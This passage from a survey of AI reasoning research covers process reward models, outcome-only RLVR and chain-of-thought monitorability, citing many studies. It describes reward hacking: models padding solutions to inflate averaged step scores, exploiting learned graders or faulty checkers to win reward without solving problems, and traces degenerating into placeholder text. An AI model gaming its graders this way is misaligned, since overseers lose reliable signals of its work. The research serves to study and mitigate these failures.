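*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison at OpenAI, with a stronger base model (GPT-4 before any RLHF), harder problems from the MATH competition set, and many more labels. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that their current process reward model (PRM) had rated highly, because each one was certain to reveal an error in the PRM. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

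The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution the PRM picked had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

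These figures measure how well a PRM chooses among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. Training a model against a PRM is a harder test of the PRM, because the model can learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates. The researchers also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% does not measure how many had sound steps.

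The large PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, so the comparison between them was uneven. The researchers therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. Some models were trained on the large PRM's labels for each step, some on its single verdict on each whole solution, and some on whether the final answer matched the answer key. The models trained on step labels chose solutions best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts chose better than those trained on the answer key. Step labels therefore seem to help both by identifying right answers with bad reasoning and by showing where a bad solution goes wrong.

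Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference in final-answer error rates between a PRM (14.1%) and an ORM (14.8%). The two studies do not contradict each other, because Uesato and colleagues used easier problems and had labels on only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues changed the base model, the problems and the amount of feedback together, so comparing the studies can't show which change mattered most.

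### Turning step scores into one score

A system that chooses among solutions needs a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, treating each as the probability that the step is correct:

$$P(\text{all steps correct})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p_k .$$

If ten steps each score 0.95, multiplying the scores gives $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. Multiplying is valid if each score $p_k$ is the probability that step $k$ is correct given that the earlier steps are. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, a step's score already covers all the steps before it, so multiplying would count the chance of an early error again at every later step.

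Other systems take the lowest score or the average. The choice matters, as these invented solutions show.

| Solution | Product | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Three steps at 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The same ten steps, plus ten trivial ones at 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores can rank a solution with three shaky steps above one with ten fairly safe steps, so it can penalize detailed solutions. If the scores are averaged instead, a step that is almost certainly wrong barely lowers the result, and padding the solution shrinks its effect further. A model trained to raise its average step score can therefore benefit from padding.

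### Labels without annotators

Most developers have looked for cheaper ways to label steps. In 2023, Math-Shepherd popularised a method that needs only an answer key. A model finishes a partial solution several times, and the score for the last step of that partial solution is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75.

The score estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. If a solution begins with 7 × 12 = 74, and the model corrects the error in six of eight continuations, the wrong step still scores 0.75. A correct step can also score zero when the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

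In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs on such labels. They used eight continuations per step and got the best results by labeling a step correct if at least one succeeded. Even this rule makes many mistakes. If the model repairs a wrong step in 10% of continuations, the step has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. If a correct step on a hard problem leads to the answer only 20% of the time, it has a 17% chance of being labeled wrong.

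The team compared PRMs trained on four sets of labels. It measured how well each PRM found the first wrong step (the ProcessBench F1 score) and how often the solution the PRM picked out of eight had the right answer, averaged over seven sets of problems.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9% | 64.3% |
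| Continuations (the team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

Training on human labels worked best for finding errors, even though these labels were the fewest and covered only MATH problems. On the hardest set, the PRM trained on human labels located 29.8% of errors and approved 86.3% of sound solutions, while the one trained on the team's continuations located 12.1% and approved only 54.4%.

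The order is almost reversed in the last column, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beat all four. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-8 accuracy is a poor test of a PRM. Some solutions reach the right answer by wrong steps, and a PRM can score higher by overlooking those errors than by catching them. In ProcessBench's solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on human labels located the error 38% of the time, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels 4%. Several public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were largely grading the answer, though their developers had built them to grade steps.

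Combining continuations with the judge helped. The team kept a solution only when both methods agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this set found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team also advises against multiplying scores that come from continuations. Each score estimates the chance of eventual success from a different point in the solution, and the last one already takes the whole solution into account. Multiplying ten scores of 0.95 gives 0.60, which is not the probability that the solution succeeds.

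The team's largest PRM, with 72 billion parameters, was much better at judging steps than the Qwen ORM of the same size, with an F1 of 78.3% on ProcessBench against 38.9%. But when each chose among eight solutions, the PRM picked a right answer only slightly more often, 69.3% of the time against 68.9%. This does not refute Lightman and colleagues, whose PRM had its largest advantage when choosing among hundreds of solutions.

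### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts three reasons from the company's report. It is hard to define a single step outside mathematics, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step grader also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so the developer has to keep retraining it as the model learns to exploit it. For R1-Zero, the version trained without example answers, DeepSeek used only fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

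*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with another learned grader, the company's reward model for helpfulness. Training against it could raise the model's score while performance on complex reasoning fell. That grader rated whole responses, so the result is evidence about learned rewards in general and only indirectly about PRMs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that PRMs bring back the exploitable learned judge that RLVR had removed.

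These objections apply mainly to training. When a PRM only picks among finished solutions, the model that wrote them has not been trained on the PRM's scores. DeepSeek's account is also one developer's explanation of why it abandoned an approach early on, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The claim that reward hacking is inevitable is too strong, because the amount depends on how training uses the step scores.

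### What the equivalence theorem covers

There is also a theoretical argument that step labels may be unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, outcome feedback (one score at the end) needs at most polynomially more data than process feedback (a score for every step) as the number of steps grows.

In their setting, a solution has $H$ steps, each step $a_h$ taken in a state $s_h$ earns a true reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$, and the data show only the total $R$. The learner looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums match the totals:

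$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2 .$$

Any method designed for process feedback can then use $\hat r$ as if a person had supplied it. The danger is that errors in $\hat r$ cancel, like the baker's two mistakes. The fitted reward may be too high for one step and too low for a later one, so the totals come out right. A new model that takes only the overrated step will then seem better than it is. Jia and colleagues bound this error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

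$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that a model $\pi$ earns, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average predicted from the fitted rewards, and $n$ is the number of solutions in the data. The set $\mathcal R$ contains the candidate reward functions and must include the true one. The constant $C$, which expresses the data-coverage assumption, is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes some step in some state to how often the model that produced the data did. If the data contain few examples of what $\pi$ does, $C$ is large and the bound is weak.

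The proof works because different routes can pass through the same state. If the errors before that state varied a lot between routes, no single error afterwards could cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong. Frequent visits to shared states therefore keep the hidden errors small.

Language models rarely have shared states of this kind. A model's state is the whole text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Suppose the data come from a model that makes 20 two-way choices at random, and the new model always makes the better choice. If a state records only the position in the sequence, the new model takes each step at most twice as often as the old one, so $C=2$. If a state records all the earlier choices, the old model reaches the new model's final state in only one of every $2^{20}$ solutions on average, so $C$ is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their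 analysis of DPO that, at the token level, their coverage condition essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. The bound still holds for text, but it loses most of its advantage.

The polynomial factors can also be large. Under the bound, the number of solutions needed for a fixed error can grow with $H^3$, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as much data. Jia and colleagues infer that any observed gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the training algorithms, rather than from one kind of data being inherently harder to learn from. That is plausible where their assumptions hold, but developers still have to use existing algorithms, which may produce such a gap.

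The theorem also doesn't cover whether a model's steps are valid, only how well the model does on the reward that the totals record. When the total is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the baker's solution earns the full reward. The theorem is therefore consistent with the DeepMind results, in which answer-only training produced about as many right answers but more faulty steps behind them.

A second theorem in the same paper explains what automatic step labels can contribute. Let $V(s)$ be the chance that a fixed model reaches the right answer from the partial solution $s$, which is what continuations estimate. The advantage of a step is the change it makes in this chance, $A_h=V(s_{h+1})-V(s_h)$ for text. Jia and colleagues prove that a model trained on these advantages has the same best strategy as one trained on the answer. For a written solution the reason is simple, because the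 changes add up to

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h=R-V(s_1),$$

where $V(s_1)$ is the same for every solution to the problem. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.75 earns 0.25, and a trivial step that leaves it at 0.75 earns nothing. If training instead paid out the chance itself at every step, ten steps at 0.75 would earn 7.5 and five would earn 3.75, so the model could gain by stretching out a promising solution. Jia and colleagues prove that rewards of this second type can lead to worse strategies.

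Labels from continuations, when used as advantages, spread the reward for the answer over the steps that helped produce it. This may speed up training, but it adds no information about whether a step is valid. That information has to come from a person, a judge or a formal check.

### Using step scores without maximising them

Recent methods are designed to use step scores in training while keeping the reliability of an answer checker. Several build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a solution.

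In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) first tried adding the average PRM score to the reward for the answer. Models trained on this combined reward wrote longer and more repetitive solutions, because extra easy steps raised the average. They were less accurate than models trained on the answer reward alone.

Their own method, PROF (process consistency filter), uses step scores only to decide which solutions to train on. The model writes more solutions than training will use. Among those with right answers, PROF keeps the ones with the highest average step scores, after a penalty for having only one step or too many. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps the ones with the lowest scores or a random selection, depending on the version. It also balances the numbers of right and wrong solutions as closely as possible. The reward still depends only on the answer, so padding a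 solution can help it get into the training set but can't raise its reward. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Answers only | Blended reward | PROF, filtering right answers | PROF, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

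The blended reward was worst in every row, which supports DeepSeek's worry about training directly on step scores. It hurt the LLaMA model most, whose solutions differ from the Qwen solutions that the PRM had learned to judge. PROF's gains are modest, and on LLaMA the version that filters both right and wrong answers did worse than training on answer grades alone. Ye and colleagues suggest filtering only the right answers when the PRM is less reliable.

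The improvement in the steps is also small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning in 8% of right answers after answer-only training and in 6% with PROF. Before any training, a Claude judge found flaws in 26% of the right answers in a separate sample from the 7-billion-parameter model. Discarding the half of that sample's right answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the PRM's scores helped but were far from reliable. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed.

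*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM to score steps only when every solution in a group is wrong, and uses the answer checker for all other groups. With the answer checker alone, all the advantages in a group with no correct solutions are zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 66% of the time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, every solution failed on 42% of MATH problems and 79% of those in a harder set. VeriGate adds each step's score to all later scores in the solution, then compares these sums within the group. Agrawal and colleagues report that it improved average accuracy on six test sets by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 12% for one with 7 billion.

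This approach relies on the PRM for the problems that are hardest for the model, and the researchers found that PRM scores match correctness less well on harder sets. They prove that a model can't gain by shifting or rescaling all the summed scores for a problem equally. But the proof doesn't cover padding, which raises sums only in the padded solution. For example, adding four steps that score 0.5 each raises the first step's sum by 2. The gate limits the harm, since the answer checker takes over as soon as one solution in the group is right.

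### Steps that a program can check

Step scores are hard to use in training because the usual step grader is a learned model. Writing the argument in Lean 4, a language for formal proofs, avoids this problem because a program can check mechanically whether each step follows.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on puzzles in which it must decide from a set of facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes a separate line of reasoning for each possible verdict before answering. The line for "true" includes a formal proof of the statement, the line for "false" includes a formal proof of its negation, and Lean checks both. Training combines a reward for the whole response with a separate reward for each line of reasoning, which affects only the tokens in that line. A valid proof can therefore earn credit even when the final answer is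 wrong, and a lucky correct answer does not fully make up for an invalid proof.

On six sets of logic problems, Chen and colleagues report average gains of 1.83% for Qwen3-8B, 6.39% for Qwen3-4B and 5.00% for Llama-3.1-8B over the strongest comparable methods. Part of the improvement may come from extra work at test time, when the model can use Lean's error messages to try to repair a failed proof up to three times.

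Lean guarantees only that the proof follows from the formal premises. If the translation from ordinary language into those premises is wrong, the model can give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean doesn't check the reasoning for "unknown", because that reasoning has to explain why neither proof is possible. It also doesn't check the plain-language argument around the proof, so a reader who relies on that argument gets no direct guarantee.

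Other kinds of checks have similar gaps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes using a program to test whether each operation in a solution meets its declared input and output types. This test can reject a step that returns text where a number belongs, but it would accept 7 × 12 = 74. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. These labels don't depend on annotators' patience or on lucky continuations, but the verifier is still a learned model, and a writer trained against it could learn to exploit its mistakes.

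## Does rewarding only the answer improve the reasoning?

In its simplest form, RLVR gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this also improves the reasoning. Whether it does depends largely on how often a model can reach the right answer without reasoning well.

### Why sound reasoning should win on average

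Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that answer-only training favours sound reasoning because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Let $p$ be the share of a model's traces that are sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound trace ends in a right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for a flawed trace. The average reward is $\mu=p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$, so the two kinds of trace differ from it by

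$$\alpha-\mu=(1-p)(\alpha-\beta),\qquad \beta-\mu=-p(\alpha-\beta).$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, sound traces score above the average and flawed ones below it. GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the difference's size but not its sign.

Suppose 40% of a model's reasoning traces are sound, and sound traces reach the correct answer 90% of the time while flawed ones do so 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.54, so sound traces average 0.36 above it and flawed ones 0.24 below.

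| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 36% of outputs | 4% |
| Flawed trace | 18% | 42% |

A third of the right answers (18 of 54) come from flawed traces. GRPO gives every right answer the same advantage, about +0.92, so training reinforces each of these flawed traces as strongly as a sound one. Sound reasoning becomes more common only because flawed traces also produce nearly all the wrong answers, which each get an advantage of about −1.08.

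The argument assumes that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ for a given problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues think that training on huge amounts of text usually ensures this, but they concede that a model may have biases that lead to right answers by coincidence, and that RLVR would then reinforce those biases. They expect $\beta$ to fall during training, which would widen the gap.

It could also rise, because "flawed" covers different kinds of traces. In the example above, suppose that a quarter of the flawed traces use a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, while the rest are right about 8% of the time. Flawed traces are still right 30% of the time on average, but the shortcut scores 0.41 above the overall average, which is further above it than sound reasoning scores. Training will first suppress the traces that usually fail. Once those are rare, most of the remaining flawed traces use the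 shortcut. Flawed traces are then right more often than sound ones, and training begins to suppress sound reasoning.

A faulty checker can have this effect from the start. In one experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the checker accepted any answer divisible by 5, so a model could earn full reward without solving the problem. In another, they hid each correct answer in the question's index number. A small model trained on these questions eventually earned more reward than one trained on clean data, but it failed when the researchers removed the hint or made it misleading.

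The same algebra applies to any feature that correlates with right answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues use it to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew longer during training. Long traces are right more often than short ones on average, so training favours long traces, even on simple problems that don't need them.

### Sound solutions among 1,024 attempts

Wen, Liu and colleagues were responding to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that RLVR raises accuracy on a single attempt, but the base model catches up when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues inferred that the base model can already produce all the correct lines of reasoning, and that RLVR only makes the model find them in fewer attempts.

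Wen, Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR. As the number of attempts grew, the base model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K and in places overtook it. But many of the base model's right answers came from bad reasoning. For example, it gave the correct answer, 480, to a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. To get there, it asserted that the rhombus must be a square and placed the intersection of the diagonals on the hyperbola, although the problem puts that point at the origin.

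CoT-Pass@K requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 results are stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training cutoff. The benefit was less clear on Math-500 and AMC23, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model was no better than the base model on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers. It had been trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

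All these results depend on the small model that judged the reasoning. The researchers had it assess each trace three times and report results for traces it approved at least once, at least twice, or all three times. The trained model scored well even under the strictest rule. If the judge wrongly approves 10% of flawed traces and its errors are independent, only 0.1% of those traces will pass all three checks. But a judge that overlooks a subtle mistake once is likely to overlook it again, so the three checks give less protection than that.

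The manual checks concentrated on hard problems where the base model had reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, so they tested the judge's ability to catch the base model's errors more than its ability to catch the trained model's. If training makes errors subtler, as it did in the reading experiment with human evaluators, the judge would miss more of them in the trained model and exaggerate that model's lead. The effect would have to be large to explain the whole gap on AIME 2025, but the study does not rule it out.

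### Flaws that survive training

Wen, Liu and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the reasoning improved. From the first steps, a growing share of the right answers to training problems had sound reasoning. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved notably within 20 steps. After 180 steps, the model gave the right answer to most of the easier training problems almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder problems, the share of answers that were right rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

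GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why such flaws persist. The model learns nothing from a group of solutions whose answers are all right or all wrong. If a model is right 99% of the time and writes 16 solutions per problem, all 16 will be right in 85% of groups. Training therefore does little more to discourage a flawed method once it nearly always reaches the right answer.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined flaws of this kind in a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards only for correct answers. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive whole number. After two failed guesses, the model wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it only for the number 1, and declared it the solution for all numbers. The researchers call this kind of unexplained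 jump to a correct result a miracle step. They sorted the flaws they found in solutions with right answers into six types.

| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Transforming an expression without checking that this is allowed, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ could be zero | 34 |
| A numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few examples | 21 |
| Miracle steps | 21 |
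| An unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| An error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33–73% of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems where its reasoning had other types of flaw. They suspect that the model had memorised many answers from its original training data, which would be an instance of the shortcut described above, but acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

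Larger models also reached some right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems for which the small model's right answers had all come from flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these problems to provoke such reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

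None of this contradicts Wen, Liu and colleagues, because Mang and colleagues measured how much flawed reasoning was present after answer-only training without comparing it to the amount before. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) likewise reports that, on school arithmetic problems, RLVR can make traces more coherent from step to step without guaranteeing that the whole trace is valid.

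Mang and colleagues show that rewarding the reasoning can work much better than rewarding only the answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem and trained a small grader to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. A model trained on these scores found a verified solution within 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, although harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer. Gemini also judged the final results, so the model rewarded for its reasoning may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. The researchers compared Gemini's judgments with those of human experts and found that they agreed well and weren't biased towards that model.

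### When the model can do without the trace

Competition-level mathematics problems are hard to solve without writing anything down. Yu and colleagues studied a broader range of tasks, 40 in all, from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checkable puzzles that includes sorting words, rotating matrices and small sudokus. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that already followed instructions, on each task separately and rewarded only its answers.

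CIR, which measures how much the answer depends on the trace, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with a value below 0.1. SR, which measures whether the trace alone points to an answer, fell on 17. Both increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, SR fell 63% of the time. Tasks that began with low values seldom improved much.

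On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet. On a task that requires a series of changes to a matrix, its accuracy rose while its traces shrank to general plans that never showed the intermediate matrices. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B, another small model in the study, finished training on a number puzzle called futoshiki with a trace that consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in its instructions.

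Yu and colleagues think this happens because the model can learn many of these tasks without reasoning in writing. To test this, they trained the same model again on each task but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote a trace was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one that answered immediately. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, writing a trace made the model 18 points more accurate.

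This comparison is good evidence that the traces with low scores were contributing little. It also fits the algebra of Wen, Liu and colleagues. If a model can work out an answer without its trace, a vague trace leads to the right answer as often as a careful one, so $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and both advantages are zero. The reward then does nothing to keep the traces careful. That would have let them drift, but it doesn't explain why so many got worse instead of staying as they were.

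### Two ways to make the trace matter

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write clear worked solutions for eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in a few of these solutions, leaving out the final answers, then applied RLVR as before. The values below are approximate.

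| Worked solutions imitated first | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from a plateau of around 30% without worked solutions to roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of them. So written reasoning could help on these tasks, but the model had not discovered how to use it from answer rewards alone. This qualifies the earlier explanation. A model may stop relying on its trace because it can't yet write a useful one, even when a useful one would make it more accurate.

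The second remedy needs no worked solutions. The researchers added SR or CIR to the reward for the answer, for example

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{SR}.$$

Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The best results came with $\lambda=1$, where a wrong answer with a self-contained trace earns as much as a right answer with a vague one, so it is somewhat surprising that accuracy did not fall. The extra reward contains no information about how to solve the task, and it did not reliably help where the model's accuracy was near zero.

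A model could exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its traces, so Yu and colleagues also calculated SR after removing any paraphrase of the question. The improvement remained. A model could exploit the CIR reward just by delaying the decisive step, but SR also rose, which suggests that delay was not the whole effect. The traces also contained more concrete steps and calculations.

### Do the findings conflict?

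The titles of the two papers suggest opposite conclusions, but the papers tested different models on different tasks and measured different properties. Wen, Liu and colleagues claim that RLVR "implicitly incentivizes correct reasoning", while Yu and colleagues claim that outcome rewards do not guarantee verifiable or causally important reasoning. A valid trace can have a CIR of zero if the model's answer was already fixed before the trace. The baker's solution had a high SR even though its reasoning was invalid.

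The metrics also count successes differently. CoT-Pass@K with 1,024 attempts requires only one sound solution, so it measures what a model can find, while CIR and SR are averages over the traces it usually writes. The average matters more to a user who receives a single output. But the trained model also led on AIME with few attempts, so that result is relevant to such a user too.

The two papers agree on hard mathematics, the only kind of task that both cover. When Yu and colleagues ran their experiment on the most difficult problems in the MATH set, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The traces also became longer and more detailed.

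For the puzzles, however, the choice of measure can't explain everything. Wen, Liu and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it is both accurate and complete. A trace that reduces a matrix problem to a general plan is incomplete, so scores on their measure would probably also have fallen on such tasks. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which applies only when sound traces succeed more often than flawed ones. But the claim in their title is too broad if it covers tasks that a model can do without written reasoning.

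It is less clear how this will change as models grow. A more capable model can do more without writing out its reasoning, so the reward could support fewer of its traces. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, however, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with higher SR on more tasks than the smaller versions did, though its CIR was still close to zero on some tasks.

### Do traces become easier to monitor?

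A third property of a trace is whether a reader can tell from it what influenced the answer, which matters to anyone who uses traces to supervise a model. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked this during RLVR in two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, mostly using cue tests. Another model, the monitor, read each trace and judged whether a cue had influenced the answer. The score was the share of influenced answers the monitor caught multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 70% and clears 80% scores 0.56, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

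The table shows how much this score rose in the first 300 training steps and how much it changed from that peak in the next 500, averaged over both models.

| Training tasks | First 300 steps | Next 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The early figures are somewhat too high because they take the highest score within the first 300 steps, so random variation can only raise them. Still, the pattern agrees with two 2025 studies that Xiong and colleagues cite. Those studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues, found early gains that later levelled off or reversed in larger models.

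The choice of training tasks made a large difference. Training the model to follow exact instructions, which a program can check, helped even when it came last. The smaller model's score peaked at 0.42 after training on the other three kinds of task, but at 0.57 when the researchers then trained it on instructions alone. Higher accuracy did not reliably make the traces more informative, and in some cases one rose while the other fell.

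The smaller model's average score fell as the training problems got harder, from 0.39 with easy mathematics problems to 0.36 with medium ones and 0.21 with hard ones. Yu and colleagues did see an improvement on hard mathematics, but their model learned to solve many of the problems, while Xiong and colleagues suspect that theirs was right too rarely to learn much. Letting the model write longer responses during training also lowered the score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, even though accuracy improved slightly.

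Because the cues are in the prompt, a model could score higher on this test by attending closely to the prompt, without its answer depending more on the trace. In models with more informative traces, both the trace and the answer drew more heavily on the prompt, while the answer drew less on the trace. Xiong and colleagues therefore also altered the conclusions of traces and checked whether the answers changed accordingly. In the larger model, the results closely tracked the cue-test scores on most tasks, but in the smaller one the match was much less consistent outside mathematics.

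An informative trace may still be unpleasant to read. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a far larger model than those in most of these experiments, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed languages. Wen, Liu and colleagues attribute this to faulty reasoning patterns in the base model, which DeepSeek corrected in R1 by first training on example solutions. A simpler explanation is that the reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't discourage switching between English and Chinese if traces that switch reach the right answer as often as traces that don't.

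Errors may also become harder to find as models improve. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested how well models could spot the errors in wrong outputs that a lightweight set of automatic checks had accepted. Models did this well for outputs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but two frontier models scored only 0.59–0.64, not far above chance, on errors of the kind they produce themselves. GPT-5.6 did better in a single blind session but still scored far below what was achieved on the small model's errors. The paper presents this comparison as motivation for further work, not as a result, because it covers only two frontier models and one set of tasks.

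## Can critics and graders trained to find flaws make reasoning more reliable?

A score alone doesn't show what is wrong with an answer. A process reward model (PRM) narrows the search to a step, but a written critique describes the flaw, so a reader can check whether it is real. This saves effort when checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. But a critic can miss flaws or invent them, so a person or another system has to check the critic too.

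### Flaws that readers would have missed

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI model trained to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. The model learned by imitating people's examples, without reinforcement learning. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques that they could accept, edit or ignore. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques, and criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without them.

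The labellers might have accepted invalid objections. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The people who had planted the flaws also judged every objection to their summaries. They considered 71% valid with the critiques and 73% without them, so the critiques helped labellers find more real flaws without noticeably lowering the quality of the objections.

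A critic of this kind can help only with flaws it puts into words. The same model had also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary was flawed, so Saunders and colleagues could compare what it detected with what it stated. They had the model write two answers to a question, then picked the better one, once using its yes-or-no judgement and once using its written critiques, after a person or a program had checked whether each critique was valid. If the yes-or-no judgement picks better answers than the critiques do, the model has some information about answer quality that its critiques leave out.

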